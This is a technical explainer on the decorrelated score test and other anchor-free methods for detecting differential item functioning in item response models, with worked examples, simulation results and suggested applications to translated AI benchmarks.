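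An error of 0.1 is realistic. In lasso theory, the penalty $\lambda$ should be proportional to $\sqrt{\log d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of respondents and the logarithm is natural. In simple cases, the lasso pulls each nonzero estimate toward zero by $\lambda$. For 5,520 parameters and 900 respondents, $\sqrt{\log d/n}$ is 0.098. More respondents wouldn't reduce the resulting shift in the test statistic, because the penalty falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ while the test multiplies the score by $\sqrt n$.

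### Subtracting the predictable part

Ning and Liu replace the focal score with the decorrelated score:

$$S(\psi,\boldsymbol\eta)=\nabla_\psi L-\mathbf w^\top\nabla_\eta L,\qquad \mathbf w^\top=\mathbf I_{\psi\eta}\,\mathbf I_{\eta\eta}^{-1}$$

The vector $\mathbf w$ contains the coefficients of the best linear prediction of the focal score from the nuisance scores. $S$ is what remains after subtracting that prediction, so it is uncorrelated with every nuisance score. Fu and Jiang (2025), in *Unifiedly Efficient Inference on All-Dimensional Targets for Large-Scale GLMs*, point out that the expected slope of $S$ with respect to the nuisance parameters, $\mathbf I_{\psi\eta}-\mathbf w^\top\mathbf I_{\eta\eta}$, is also zero by the definition of $\mathbf w$. A small error in $\boldsymbol\eta$ therefore has no first-order effect on $S$, which keeps the test valid.

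In the two-parameter example, $w=0.6$. The error of 0.1 raises the focal score by 0.06 and the nuisance score by 0.1, so the decorrelated score changes by $0.06-0.6\times0.1=0$. Its variance is $1-0.6^2=0.64$, so the analyst divides the score by its standard deviation, 0.8. The resulting statistic is centered on 0, and the test has a false rejection rate of 5%.

The idea is much older than the lasso. According to *Near-boundary asymptotics for profile score statistics* (2026), a statistic of this kind reduces to Neyman's 1959 statistic if the error in the nuisance estimate shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. It also equals Rao's statistic when the nuisance scores are zero, as they normally are under maximum likelihood. Rao's test therefore decorrelates implicitly, as Ning and Liu remark. The lasso instead leaves every nonzero penalized parameter with a score of absolute value exactly $\lambda$, and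 the term $\mathbf w^\top\nabla_\eta L$ uses these nonzero scores to correct the focal score.

Each score can be drawn as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation, with uncorrelated scores at right angles. The nuisance scores and their combinations form a plane, and the focal score points out of it at an angle. The focal score's shadow on the plane is the part that the nuisance scores predict, and the perpendicular from the plane to the arrow's tip is the decorrelated score. In the example, the focal arrow has length 1, its shadow 0.6 and the perpendicular 0.8.

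The efficient score is the part of the score of interest that is perpendicular to the nuisance scores. Ning and Liu also assume that the projection needs only a few nuisance scores, which means that its coefficient vector $\mathbf w$ is sparse. Without a restriction of this kind, a few hundred respondents would be too few to estimate 5,519 coefficients. Wang and colleagues use the same sparse projection for DIF.

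Logistic regression gives a more concrete picture. If abilities were known, an analyst could test an item for uniform DIF by regressing the answers $Y_i$ on a language indicator $Z_i$ (1 for Swahili, 0 for English) and on other covariates $\mathbf X_i$, including ability. With $p_i$ as the predicted chance of a correct answer when language has no effect, the decorrelated score is

$$S=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (Y_i-p_i)\,(Z_i-\mathbf w^\top\mathbf X_i)$$

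The decorrelated score multiplies two residuals for each respondent and sums the products. The first, $Y_i-p_i$, is how much better or worse the respondent did than expected. The second, $Z_i-\mathbf w^\top\mathbf X_i$, is the part of the language indicator that ability and the other covariates don't predict. If most of the weak respondents are working in Swahili, an error in the estimated effect of ability would look like an effect of Swahili. The second residual reduces this problem by giving less weight to respondents whose language is easy to predict from their ability, since they provide little evidence about the effect of language itself. For example, if a Swahili respondent with a 70% chance of success fails, and the covariates predict 0.8 for its language indicator, it contributes $-0.7\times(1-0.8)=-0.14$ to the sum, compared with $-0.7$ in the ordinary score.

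### The algorithm in three steps

1. Fit the whole model with a penalty, and keep the estimate $\hat{\boldsymbol\eta}$. The lasso is one option, but the theory also allows nonconvex penalties, which shrink large parameters less.
2. Estimate $\mathbf w$ by the vector $\hat{\mathbf w}$ with the smallest total absolute size that satisfies the following constraint, in which $\hat{\boldsymbol\xi}$ is the full set of estimates from step 1 and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry:

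$$\big\|\nabla^2_{\psi\eta}L(\hat{\boldsymbol\xi})-\mathbf w^\top\nabla^2_{\eta\eta}L(\hat{\boldsymbol\xi})\big\|_\infty\le\lambda'$$

3. Compute the test statistic, and reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level if it falls outside ±1.96:

$$U=\frac{\sqrt n\,\hat S(0,\hat{\boldsymbol\eta})}{\sqrt{\hat I_{\psi|\eta}}},\qquad \hat S=\nabla_\psi L-\hat{\mathbf w}^\top\nabla_\eta L,\qquad \hat I_{\psi|\eta}=\nabla^2_{\psi\psi}L(\hat{\boldsymbol\xi})-\hat{\mathbf w}^\top\nabla^2_{\eta\psi}L(\hat{\boldsymbol\xi})$$

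The constraint in step 2 limits how sensitive the decorrelated score can be to any one nuisance parameter. Setting $\lambda'=0$ would eliminate this sensitivity, but would require inverting the troublesome matrix. A small tolerance allows a sparse solution instead. With $\lambda'=0.05$ in the two-parameter example, any $w$ between 0.55 and 0.65 satisfies the constraint, and the procedure picks the smallest, 0.55. This estimator is a version of the Dantzig selector, a close relative of the lasso. A lasso regression of the focal score on the nuisance scores would also work.

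Ning and Liu found that the test usually performs better in finite samples if the analyst refits the selected parameters without the penalty after step 1. One penalized fit is enough for all the tests, but each focal parameter needs its own $\mathbf w$. Testing every DIF parameter in the MGSM model would mean repeating step 2 for each of 5,000 parameters, solving for 5,519 coefficients each time.

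Plugging in lasso estimates without the correction can hide an effect as well as produce a false one. Suppose that, in the two-parameter example, a lasso fit with $\lambda=0.1$ sets $\psi$ to 0 and gives $\eta$ a negative value. The nuisance score is then 0.1. If the focal score is −0.004, the uncorrected statistic is $30\times(-0.004)=-0.12$, which looks like no effect. The decorrelated score is $-0.004-0.6\times0.1=-0.064$, so the corrected statistic is $30\times(-0.064)/0.8=-2.4$, with a p-value of 0.016.

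### What the guarantee rests on

The first version of the paper, Ning and Liu's *A General Theory of Hypothesis Tests and Confidence Regions* (2014), shows most clearly how the estimation errors combine. Besides independent respondents from a single population and a correct model (a later theorem covers a wrong one), it makes four main assumptions:

- The estimates of $\boldsymbol\eta$ and $\mathbf w$ are close to the true values. Their total absolute errors are at most about $r_\eta$ and $r_w$, which shrink to zero as the number of respondents grows.
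- At the true parameter values, the largest nuisance score is at most about $r_{\text{noise}}$, which also shrinks to zero.
- Everywhere between the estimated and the true nuisance parameters, the sensitivity of $\hat S$ to each of them is at most about $r_{\text{stab}}$, which shrinks to zero too.
- At the true values, the decorrelated score is approximately normal, and the partial information is not close to zero.

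Theorem 3.5 then bounds the difference between the score that the analyst computes and the ideal one, up to a constant factor:

$$\sqrt n\,\big|\hat S(0,\hat{\boldsymbol\eta})-S(0,\boldsymbol\eta^*)\big|\;\lesssim\;\sqrt n\,\big(r_w\,r_{\text{noise}}+r_\eta\,r_{\text{stab}}\big)$$

If the right side goes to zero, the standardized score is approximately standard normal under the null hypothesis. This holds because the difference splits into two products of small quantities: the error in $\mathbf w$ times the nuisance scores, and the error in $\boldsymbol\eta$ times the remaining sensitivity. The naive method instead multiplies a small error by a cross information that is not small. If the analyst in the example uses $w=0.5$ instead of 0.6 and again has $\eta$ wrong by 0.1, the score shifts by $30\times0.1\times0.1=0.3$, compared with 1.8 for the naive method, and the false rejection rate is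 about 7% rather than 44%.

For linear regression, the condition becomes

$$\frac{\max(s,s')\,\log d}{\sqrt n}\to0$$

where $s$ is the number of nonzero parameters and $s'$ the number of nonzero entries in $\mathbf w$. Ning and Liu obtain the same condition for logistic regression. If it carried over unchanged to item response models, it would be very demanding, because $s$ would include the ordinary intercepts and slopes of the items. MGSM has 500 of those, and with 900 respondents the expression would be about 144. The bound treats every error as if it disturbed the test as much as possible, so a large value does not show that the test fails. It does mean that this theorem gives no assurance that the test works.

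The 2014 version also derives the power of the test. For a small true effect, the statistic is centered at a distance of $\sqrt n\,|\psi|\sqrt{I_{\psi|\eta}}$ from zero. If $\psi=0.1$ in the example, that distance is 2.4 and the power is 67%. If the analyst knew $\eta$ exactly, the distance would be 3 and the power would be 85%.

The loss grows as the two parameters become harder to separate. If the off-diagonal entries were 0.95 instead of 0.6, the power would be only 16%. If they were 1, the partial information would be zero and the test would be impossible. The partial information is also zero if the analyst lets every item have DIF without an assumption, such as sparsity, that fixes the scale.

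### A corrected estimate and its interval

The decorrelated score also gives an estimate of the size of the effect. In principle, the analyst could look for the value of $\psi$ at which $\hat S$ is zero, but there may be several such values. Ning and Liu instead take a single step from the penalized estimate $\hat\psi$:

$$\tilde\psi=\hat\psi-\frac{\hat S(\hat\psi,\hat{\boldsymbol\eta})}{\hat I_{\psi|\eta}},\qquad \text{95\% confidence interval: }\ \tilde\psi\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n\,\hat I_{\psi|\eta}}}$$

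In the example where the lasso set $\psi$ to 0, the one-step estimate is $0+0.064/0.64=0.1$, and the interval runs from 0.018 to 0.182. Ordinary maximum likelihood would also have given 0.1, so the step removes all of the lasso's shrinkage. The match is exact only because $L$ is quadratic in this example. In large samples, the one-step estimator has the smallest variance generally achievable when the nuisance parameters are unknown. The proof in the 2014 version needs slightly stronger conditions for the interval than for the test.

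Unlike a lasso estimate of zero, an interval shows how much DIF is consistent with the data. In logistic regression, when the chance of success is 50% and half the respondents are in each language, $I_{\psi|\eta}$ for a difficulty shift is at most $0.25\times0.25=0.0625$, even if abilities are known. The interval is then at least ±0.78 logits for 100 respondents and ±0.26 for 900. A sample of 100 would usually be enough to detect item B's shift of 1.32 logits, but not a shift of half a logit.

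The de-sparsified lasso, from *On Asymptotically Optimal Confidence Regions and Tests for High-Dimensional Models* (van de Geer, Bühlmann and colleagues, 2014), gives nearly the same result but is derived differently. It starts from the lasso's optimality conditions, corrects the bias of the estimate and then applies a Wald test. For linear regression, it is identical to the one-step estimator if the analyst also estimates $\mathbf w$ by the lasso. Fu and Jiang describe the two approaches as the key techniques in the field. The decorrelated score is more general because it works with other penalties and any suitable loss function, which makes it easier to apply to an item response model.

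### Why the lasso need not select the right items

The theorem requires the nuisance estimates to have a small total error, but it doesn't require the lasso to set the right ones to zero. Suppose the true value of $\eta$ is −0.1 and the lasso sets it to zero. The estimate is then too high by 0.1, as in the first example, and the decorrelated score again doesn't change. Refitting the selected model without the penalty would not help the naive test, because the refitted model still lacks $\eta$ and the focal score is off by the same 1.8 standard deviations.

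The analyst evaluates $\hat S$ at $\psi=0$ whether or not the lasso selected the focal parameter, so every DIF parameter gets a p-value. Ning and Liu's results require neither the irrepresentable condition nor a minimum size for the real effects. In the 2014 version, they also prove that the Type I error approaches its nominal level uniformly over all sufficiently sparse nuisance parameters. This is stronger than convergence for each fixed set of values, because it rules out the possibility that at every sample size, however large, some small nuisance effects would spoil the test.

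This protection reduces the test's power somewhat. If $\eta$ were zero and the analyst could rely on the lasso to find that out, the test could ignore $\eta$ and reach the 85% power from the earlier calculation instead of 67%. The 2014 version describes a modified test that achieves this kind of gain, but that test requires the irrepresentable condition and needs every nonzero nuisance parameter to be large enough for the lasso to detect, and both assumptions are hard to defend for DIF.

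Selective inference, which Lockhart, Taylor, Lee and others developed for the lasso, deals with selection differently, by computing p-values conditional on which variables the lasso selected. Suppose that 250 items have no DIF, with independent standard normal test statistics, and that the lasso keeps every item whose statistic is beyond ±1.5. It would keep about 33 items, and 12 or 13 of those would also be beyond ±1.96. Without that conditioning, about 37% of the selected items would therefore look significant, although none has DIF.

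In this simplified case, selective inference would raise the threshold to about 2.7, so that only 5% of the selected clean items, or one or two, are falsely flagged. The decorrelated score test keeps the threshold at 1.96 and applies it to all 250 items, which again produces 12 or 13 false flags. Both error rates are correct, but selective inference measures its rate among the selected items, while the decorrelated score test uses all items. The decorrelated score test seems more natural for checking a whole benchmark, since items that the lasso dropped may still have DIF. However, anyone who applies it only to the items the lasso selected should expect far more than 5% of the clean ones to look significant.

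The analyst can also solve this by splitting the sample, selecting items using half the respondents and testing them on the other half. This keeps the p-values valid but makes the confidence intervals about 40% wider. Ning and Liu's method uses all respondents for both steps.

### How the test performed in simulations

Ning and Liu tested the method on simulated data with 200 observations and 100, 200 or 500 parameters, only two or three of which were nonzero. The correlation between neighboring covariates ranged from 0.25 to 0.75. The table shows how often the test rejected a true null hypothesis at the 5% level. Each range covers 16 settings.

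| Model | 100 parameters | 200 parameters | 500 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4.4–5.5% | 4.7–5.9% | 4.0–5.8% |
| Logistic regression | 4.5–5.6% | 4.2–5.5% | 3.2–6.9% |
| Poisson regression | 4.3–6.1% | 4.6–6.8% | 6.0–7.4% |

The 2014 version reports using 500 simulated datasets, so chance could easily move a rate by a percentage point or two. Chance may explain much of the spread for logistic regression, the closest of the three to an item response model. It is a less convincing explanation for Poisson regression, a model for counts, because all 16 of its rates with 500 parameters were above 5%.

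In the most demanding linear setting, the error rates were close to 5% even though $\max(s,s')\log d/\sqrt n$, which should go to zero, was about 1.3. The test can therefore keep its error rate near 5% when this expression is not small. But the simulated conditions were favorable to the test. The covariates were correlated in a chain, so in the linear model a single neighboring covariate was enough to predict the tested one as well as all the others could together, and the true $\mathbf w$ had just one nonzero entry. None of the models had an unobserved variable like ability.

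For linear regression, Ning and Liu also ran the de-sparsified lasso and a similar debiased estimator on the same data. The error rates were close, between 3.9% and 6.5%, and the decorrelated score test had slightly more power. Zhou's (2021) bachelor's thesis, *An Application of a General Theory to Sparse High Dimensional models*, repeated the exercise with only 100 observations. The method did well in all three models with as many parameters as observations. With two or five times as many parameters as observations, it still did well for linear regression but poorly for Poisson regression.

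## The test applied to differential item functioning

Ning and Liu tried their method on regressions in which the analyst observes every variable. A DIF analysis is harder because nobody observes ability, and because a less able group produces the same data as a group for which the test is uniformly harder. Wang and colleagues adapted the decorrelated score test to this problem in a manuscript dated June 2023. The manuscript presents most of its results as graphs, but the doctoral dissertation behind it, *Testing Differential Item Functioning by Regularized Moderated Nonlinear Factor Analysis* (Wang, 2022), reports many of the numbers.

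### From one parameter to a whole item

An item has no DIF only if none of the characteristics in $\mathbf x$ affects its intercept or its slope. With $K$ characteristics, that makes $2K$ focal parameters, which Wang and colleagues test together. The nuisance parameters are the other items' DIF parameters, the ordinary intercepts and slopes of all the items, and the parameters for the groups' abilities. The vector $\mathbf w$ becomes a matrix $\mathbf W$ with one column for each focal parameter, and the decorrelated score becomes a vector $\hat{\mathbf S}$ with $2K$ entries. The test statistic combines these entries into one number:

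$$T=n\,\hat{\mathbf S}(\mathbf 0,\hat{\boldsymbol\eta})^\top\,\hat{\mathbf I}_{\psi|\eta}^{-1}\,\hat{\mathbf S}(\mathbf 0,\hat{\boldsymbol\eta})$$

If the item has no DIF and the theory applies, $T$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $2K$ degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of the sum of the squares of $2K$ independent standard normal variables.

With a single characteristic, the analyst flags the item at the 5% level if $T$ exceeds 5.99. When the entries of the decorrelated score are uncorrelated, $T$ is the sum of the squared single-parameter statistics. Statistics of 1.8 for the intercept and 1.9 for the slope give $T=6.85$, so the analyst flags the item even though neither statistic exceeds 1.96. Statistics of 2.2 and 0.3 give $T=4.93$, so the analyst doesn't flag the item, but would have if testing the intercept alone.

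The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the factor model with a lasso penalty on the DIF parameters, using the penalized EM algorithm.
2. Compute each respondent's contribution to every score. For an effect on the intercept, this is the answer (1 or 0) minus the predicted chance of success, multiplied by the characteristic. For an effect on the slope, multiply by ability as well. Because ability is unknown, average over the weighted grid of abilities from the E-step.
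3. For each focal parameter, run a lasso regression of its contributions on those of the nuisance parameters, with penalty $\lambda'$. The coefficients form one column of $\hat{\mathbf W}$.
4. Set the item's DIF parameters to zero, compute $T$ and compare it with the threshold.

Testing many parameters at once can reduce power when only one group has a problem. For MGSM, with its ten translations, each item would have 20 focal parameters and a threshold of 31.4. If a fault affects only the Swahili version, and a test of the two Swahili parameters would catch it 80% of the time, the test of all 20 might catch it less than 40% of the time. The analyst can test the two Swahili parameters by themselves, since the method works for any subset of the DIF parameters.

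### Parameters that no amount of data can separate

Without anchors, some of the model's parameters are redundant, because a shift in a group's average ability is equivalent to a shift in all its item intercepts. In the 1PL model with two groups, if $\gamma$ is the ability difference and $\beta_j$ is the DIF of item $j$, the scores therefore satisfy

$$\nabla_\gamma L=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\nabla_{\beta_j}L$$

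whatever the data are. The 2PL model has a second redundancy of this kind, which involves the spread of abilities and the items' slopes.

Wang and colleagues point out that, in such a model, the nuisance information matrix generally has no inverse, so the analyst can't compute $\mathbf W$ from its formula. They instead use the lasso regression in step 3, which makes its prediction from only a few nuisance scores and should leave out the redundant ones.

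The lasso regression avoids the inversion, but the redundancy also causes a deeper problem. For item 1, rearranging the equation gives

$$\nabla_{\beta_1}L=\nabla_\gamma L-\sum_{j=2}^{J}\nabla_{\beta_j}L$$

The nuisance scores on the right predict the focal score on the left perfectly. Subtracting the full prediction would make both the decorrelated score and the partial information zero for any dataset. These two quantities can be nonzero only because $\lambda'$ penalizes the weights that the perfect prediction requires. In a test of 12 items, that prediction needs a weight of 1 or −1 on each of 12 nuisance scores.

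Suppose all 12 items behave alike, and the lasso regression selects a prediction with a smaller penalty that uses the score of the ability difference but none of the other items' DIF scores. The decorrelated score then compares item 1 with the average of the other 11, much as if they were all anchors. DIF that the penalized fit has estimated correctly does not distort this comparison. But if the fit understates the DIF of five other items by 0.2 logits each, all in the same direction, item 1 will appear to have DIF of $5\times0.2/11=0.09$ logits in the opposite direction. Including those five items' DIF scores in the prediction would remove the error, but including all 11 would leave no information for testing item 1. In effect, $\lambda'$ helps determine which items serve as anchors.

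Ning and Liu's theory addresses regressions in which the estimated information matrix has no inverse but would have one with enough respondents. In a DIF model without anchors, even the true matrix has no inverse. Wang and colleagues rely on sparsity to fix the scale in practice, but they don't include it in Ning and Liu's theorem.

### A simulation with twelve items

The main evidence that the test works for DIF is a simulation. Wang and colleagues took the ordinary item parameters from British answers to the Revised Eysenck Personality Questionnaire. They simulated 500, 1,000 or 2,500 respondents answering 12 items. Each respondent had three characteristics, which imitated gender, age and the product of the two. None, three or six of the items had DIF. The model has 102 parameters. Six of these are focal for each item, so the threshold for $T$ is 12.6.

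The simulation used 500 datasets for each of the nine combinations. If a test's true error rate is 5%, its observed rate over 500 datasets should fall between 3.1% and 6.9% about 95% of the time.

The decorrelated score test was compared with three other methods. The first, lasso selection alone, flags an item if the penalized fit leaves any of its DIF parameters nonzero. The second refits the selected model without the penalty and tests the effects that remain. The third is a Wald test that uses items 11 and 12, which never had DIF, as known anchors.

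The DIF was moderate. In item 1, which had the largest DIF, respondents of average age with an ability of 0 had a 50% chance of success if they were of one gender and 38% if they were of the other. Wang first tried effects twice as large, but in that trial run every method had more than 90% power even with 500 respondents. The methods' power therefore hardly differs when DIF is large. Halving the effects made differences between the methods easier to see.

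Even the condition with six DIF items was a fairly easy test of the sparsity assumption. The effects of gender on the six intercepts were −0.5, 0.25, −0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and −0.25, which add up to zero. Because half the items had no DIF and the effects on the rest were spread evenly on both sides of zero, the median rule also finds the right scale. No condition had DIF that all ran in one direction.

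### False flags and power

The table shows how often each penalized method flagged items. The first three numeric columns are for items without DIF, so lower is better as long as power doesn't drop. The last column gives the range of power across the three DIF items with 500 respondents.

| Method | False flags, no DIF anywhere | False flags, 3 DIF items | False flags, 6 DIF items | Power, 3 DIF items, 500 respondents |
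|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso alone | under 2% | at most 3% | about 14% for some items | 18–80% |
| Refitting | under 2% | at most 3% | about 9% for one item | 18–80% |
| Decorrelated score test | 3.1–6.9% | 3–7% | 3–7% | 38–85% |

Of the three methods, only the decorrelated score test kept its false flag rate near 5% regardless of how many other items had DIF. The lasso flagged items too rarely when there was little DIF and too often when there was a lot. Refitting had the same problem to a lesser degree, and its false flag rate returned to the normal range with 2,500 respondents.

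The Wald test used two items known to be free of DIF as anchors, but still did worse than one might expect. With no DIF and 500 respondents, it flagged between 5% and 11% of the datasets, depending on the item. In larger samples, it flagged between 3% and 7%. Wang suggests that different or additional anchors would help. Wang and colleagues write that their own test controls false flags well even compared with this "oracle solution", but the oracle had only two anchors.

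Part of the difference in power arises because the methods had different false flag rates. The decorrelated score test allows 5% false flags, while the lasso had at most 3% in the same condition. For the item with the least DIF, the score test had 38% power and the lasso had 18%. A chi-square test with six degrees of freedom and 38% power at the 5% level would have about 30% power at the 3% level, so the gap would shrink from 20 points to about 12 if both methods had a false flag rate of 3%. With larger samples, every method detected each DIF item at least 80% of the time.

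### Estimates and standard errors

The one-step estimator, which corrects the lasso estimates with the decorrelated score, removed most of the shrinkage. Its bias on the DIF parameters ranged from −0.03 to 0.06, while the true nonzero effects ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 in absolute size. Refitting reduced the lasso's bias by 3% to 92%, depending on the item. Refitting did poorly on slope effects because the lasso had often dropped them.

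The correction worked less well for the ordinary slopes of items with DIF, which it underestimated by 0.05 to 0.17. Its estimates of slope DIF also varied more than those of the other methods, especially in small samples.

Wang checked the standard errors by dividing the average reported standard error by the actual spread of the estimates across datasets. A ratio of 1 is ideal. The one-step estimator's ratio was 0.95 to 1.08 for slope DIF and 0.90 to 1.02 for intercept DIF. At 0.90, a nominal 95% confidence interval would contain the true value about 92% of the time, which is tolerable. Refitting understated the standard errors by as much as 80%, but part of that figure is an artifact of Wang counting the standard error as zero whenever the lasso had dropped the effect.

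Item 7, a clean item with the highest discrimination of the 12, behaved worse than the others. In small samples, its one-step estimates were skewed and highly variable, and their standard errors were too small. AI benchmarks may well contain items with extreme parameters, so an analyst should check for them before trusting an individual confidence interval.

The estimates of the group ability parameters were the weakest. The one-step correction barely reduced their bias, which reached about 0.05 when the true effects on average ability were only −0.2. Their standard errors were too large for the effects of age and too small for those of gender. Both problems were worse in larger samples, although more data should normally make them disappear.

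Wang suspects that the penalty is responsible, because in preliminary runs the correction worked better if the first fit also penalized the ability parameters. The redundancy described above suggests another explanation. To correct the ability parameters, Wang treated all the item parameters, including every DIF parameter, as nuisance parameters. Together, the DIF scores perfectly predict the score of an ability difference, so treating them all as nuisance scores leaves no information about that difference. Whatever the cause, an analyst with a translated benchmark could use the method to look for faulty Swahili items, but shouldn't rely on its one-step estimate of how much less able the models are in Swahili.

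### A penalty chosen with inside knowledge

In practice, an analyst has to choose $\lambda$ from the data. In the pilot study, BIC worked better when Wang computed it after refitting. Wang therefore used this version on pilot datasets with 500 respondents, averaged the penalties it chose, and then fixed $\lambda$ for the main simulation at

$$\lambda=\frac{c}{\sqrt n},\qquad c=0.83,\ 0.69\ \text{or}\ 0.57\ \text{for 0, 3 or 6 DIF items}$$

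The penalty was therefore 45% higher when no items had DIF than when six did. An analyst would not know how many items have DIF, since the analysis is meant to find that out. The comparison between the three penalized methods is still fair, because they all used the same $\lambda$, but all three may do worse in practice. An analyst could choose the penalty for each dataset with the refitted BIC, but that choice would vary between samples, and the simulation doesn't show how much this would affect the results.

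Wang describes a 2021 simulation by William Belzak in which the lasso's false flag rate rose as the sample grew from 500 to 2,000 respondents. The rate went from 3% to 9% when differential item functioning (DIF) was small, and from 10% to 14% when it was large. Wang suggests that the lasso may have failed to select the right items, or that the algorithm may have contained an error.

The decorrelated score test should be less sensitive to $\lambda$ because it does not depend on which items the lasso selects. But it has a second penalty, $\lambda'$, which Wang and colleagues set equal to $\lambda$, partly because Ning and Liu found the choice of $\lambda'$ unimportant in regressions. This may not hold for DIF. In a regression, lowering $\lambda'$ brings the prediction closer to the correct one, but in a DIF model without anchors it also brings the prediction closer to the perfect one that leaves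 nothing to test. A simulation that varied $\lambda'$ would be easy to run and would help settle the question.

### Assumptions that remain unverified

Wang and colleagues state in a footnote that they have not yet verified the test's assumptions for latent variable models, which are models with an unobserved variable such as ability. In the appendix they write that the verification will follow "in the final dissertation". The corresponding appendix of the 2022 dissertation repeats the promise and lists the same four assumptions but does not prove them for the factor model. The chi-square distribution of $T$ is therefore a conjecture for DIF, supported by the simulation.

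The first assumption is probably the hardest to prove. It requires the estimates of the model parameters and of $\mathbf W$ to approach their true values as the number of respondents grows. For regressions, such proofs usually rely on a convex loss function, which the factor model doesn't have. The estimate of $\mathbf W$ also depends on the estimates from the first step, so errors in those estimates affect it too. For a DIF model, it is also unclear what the "true" $\mathbf W$ is, since its formula contains an inverse that generally doesn't exist.

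Wang and colleagues also assume that the number of parameters stays fixed while the number of respondents grows. Ning and Liu designed the test for a much harder setting. Even the smallest simulated sample had almost five respondents for each of the 102 parameters. The full MGSM model, with its 5,520 parameters, would need about 27,000 respondents to match that ratio. The dissertation leaves the high-dimensional case to future research.

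*Inference on Generalized Latent Variable Models with High-Dimensional Responses and Covariates* (Ouyang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing the missing theory, and it explains the difficulty in similar terms. If abilities were known, the matrix of second derivatives would be safely invertible. When they are unknown, errors in the estimated effects of the characteristics can offset errors in the parameters that describe ability, so the fit barely changes and the matrix is nearly singular.

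Ouyang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by alternating between two easier problems. They hold the abilities fixed and estimate each item's parameters with a lasso penalty, then hold those parameters fixed and estimate the abilities. After alternating, they apply a one-step correction modeled on Ning and Liu's, treating the estimated abilities as data. They prove that the corrected estimates are approximately normal, so they can compute p-values and confidence intervals. They apply the method to PISA 2022, the international school assessment.

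Ouyang and colleagues' result doesn't fill the gap in Wang and colleagues' argument, because the two procedures differ. Wang and colleagues average over a normal distribution of abilities, while Ouyang and colleagues estimate an ability for every respondent, which requires many items as well as many respondents. Their model also covers only uniform DIF, because it lets a characteristic change an item's intercept but not its slope.

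The method also has its own sparsity condition. With the simplest starting estimate and a limited number of effects per item, the number of items with DIF must grow more slowly than both the number of items and the number of respondents, so the proportion of items with DIF must shrink toward zero. A benchmark in which a third of the items have DIF would be hard to reconcile with that condition. Still, the paper shows that a valid correction of this kind is possible when ability is unobserved, which was far from obvious in 2023.

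The manuscript by Wang and colleagues doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal, but the lasso approach they set out to improve has. Belzak and Bauer (2024) published a penalized EM algorithm for the same factor model in *Using Regularization to Identify Measurement Bias Across Multiple Background Characteristics*. To get valid p-values without known anchors, Wallin and Huang recommend accounting for how the analyst fixed the scale, and they cite Chen and colleagues' method as an example rather than the decorrelated score test. Wang and colleagues planned to release their code once a journal accepted the manuscript, so anyone trying the test on a benchmark may have to program it from the equations in the manuscript.

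## Other tests that need no known anchor items

Other tests also give a p-value for each item when nobody knows which items are clean. Most handle fewer covariates than the decorrelated score test, but they are simpler, and some have working software.

### The smallest total DIF, with confidence intervals

Chen and colleagues set the ability difference between two groups at the value that makes the total size of the DIF as small as possible. Their main model allows only uniform DIF, so the log-odds of a correct answer are $d_j+\beta_jx+a_j\theta$, where $\beta_j$ is the item's DIF. The estimation has two steps:

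1. Set $\beta_1=0$, as if item 1 were an anchor, and fit the model by ordinary maximum likelihood. This gives provisional estimates $\tilde\beta_j$ and $\tilde a_j$ for the items, and $\tilde\gamma$ for the focal group's average ability relative to the reference group's.
2. Find the shift $\hat t$ that minimizes $\sum_j|\tilde\beta_j-\tilde a_jt|$. The final estimates are $\tilde\beta_j-\tilde a_j\hat t$ for the DIF and $\tilde\gamma+\hat t$ for the ability difference.

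The method can still give the correct result when the temporary anchor is a bad item. If the analyst chooses item 5, the badly translated item in the five-item example, then after step 1 the Swahili group looks 1.7 logits less able than the English group, and items 1 to 4 look 1.2 logits too easy in Swahili. The provisional DIF estimates are 1.2 for items 1 to 4 and 0 for item 5, so their median is 1.2. Subtracting the median leaves no DIF in items 1 to 4 and makes item 5 harder by 1.2 logits. The ability difference becomes $-1.7+1.2=-0.5$, which is correct.

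The median's standard error has no simple formula here, so Chen and colleagues use what they describe as a parametric bootstrap. They draw 10,000 sets of estimates from the normal distribution that describes the uncertainty of step 1, and repeat step 2 for each. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval for each item's DIF. The p-value is the share of draws in which the simulated error is larger than the estimated DIF. Because every draw has its own median, the interval includes the uncertainty about the scale, which p-values after purification do not include.

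Their theorem shows that the estimates approach the true values if the sparsity condition holds, but it doesn't apply to the intervals. These could be too wide or too narrow, because the clean items all tie at the median in the true model, and a bootstrap can get the spread of an estimate wrong when there are ties. The simulations suggest that this matters little in practice.

Those simulations had 25 items, 500 or 1,000 respondents in two equal groups, and DIF in 5, 10 or 14 items. The 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues also used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of clean items among the flagged ones. With accurate p-values and a target of 5%, the rate should be roughly 5% times the share of clean items, or 4%, 3% and 2.2% for 5, 10 and 14 DIF items. The average rates were 3.7%, 2.7% and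 2.2%.

The method also ranked items well. With 500 respondents, small DIF and items of moderate difficulty, it ranked a DIF item as more suspicious than a clean one about 94% of the time, compared with 80% for the lasso. A likelihood ratio test did so about 86% of the time with one known anchor and 92% with ten. When DIF was large, every method was above 98%.

In the condition with 14 DIF items, only 11 of the 25 items had no DIF. The median still fell on one of those 11 because eight of the DIF effects were positive and six were negative.

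Chen and colleagues then analyzed the answers of 823 women and 609 men to the Revised Eysenck Personality Questionnaire, which also supplied the item parameters for Wang, Liu and Harring's simulation. They flagged 4 of 32 psychoticism items, 11 of 23 extraversion items and 10 of 24 neuroticism items. For example, men were less likely than equally neurotic women to say that their feelings are easily hurt.

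The lasso flagged 18 of the same 25 items and nine others. It did not flag "Do you have many friends?", which had a p-value of 0.0004, but it did flag a neuroticism item with a p-value of 0.19. Nobody knows which items truly have DIF, so the disagreement doesn't show which method is better. The extraversion result is a little worrying for Chen and colleagues' method, because 11 of 23 items is close to half.

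Chen and colleagues outline extensions to non-uniform DIF, several groups and continuous covariates, but do not test them. *Statistical Analysis of Large-scale Item Response Data under Measurement Non-invariance* (Ouyang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) develops a version for many groups. It minimizes the total DIF over all items and countries, so no country has to be the reference. It works if DIF is sparse enough, or balanced enough, within each country and within each item.

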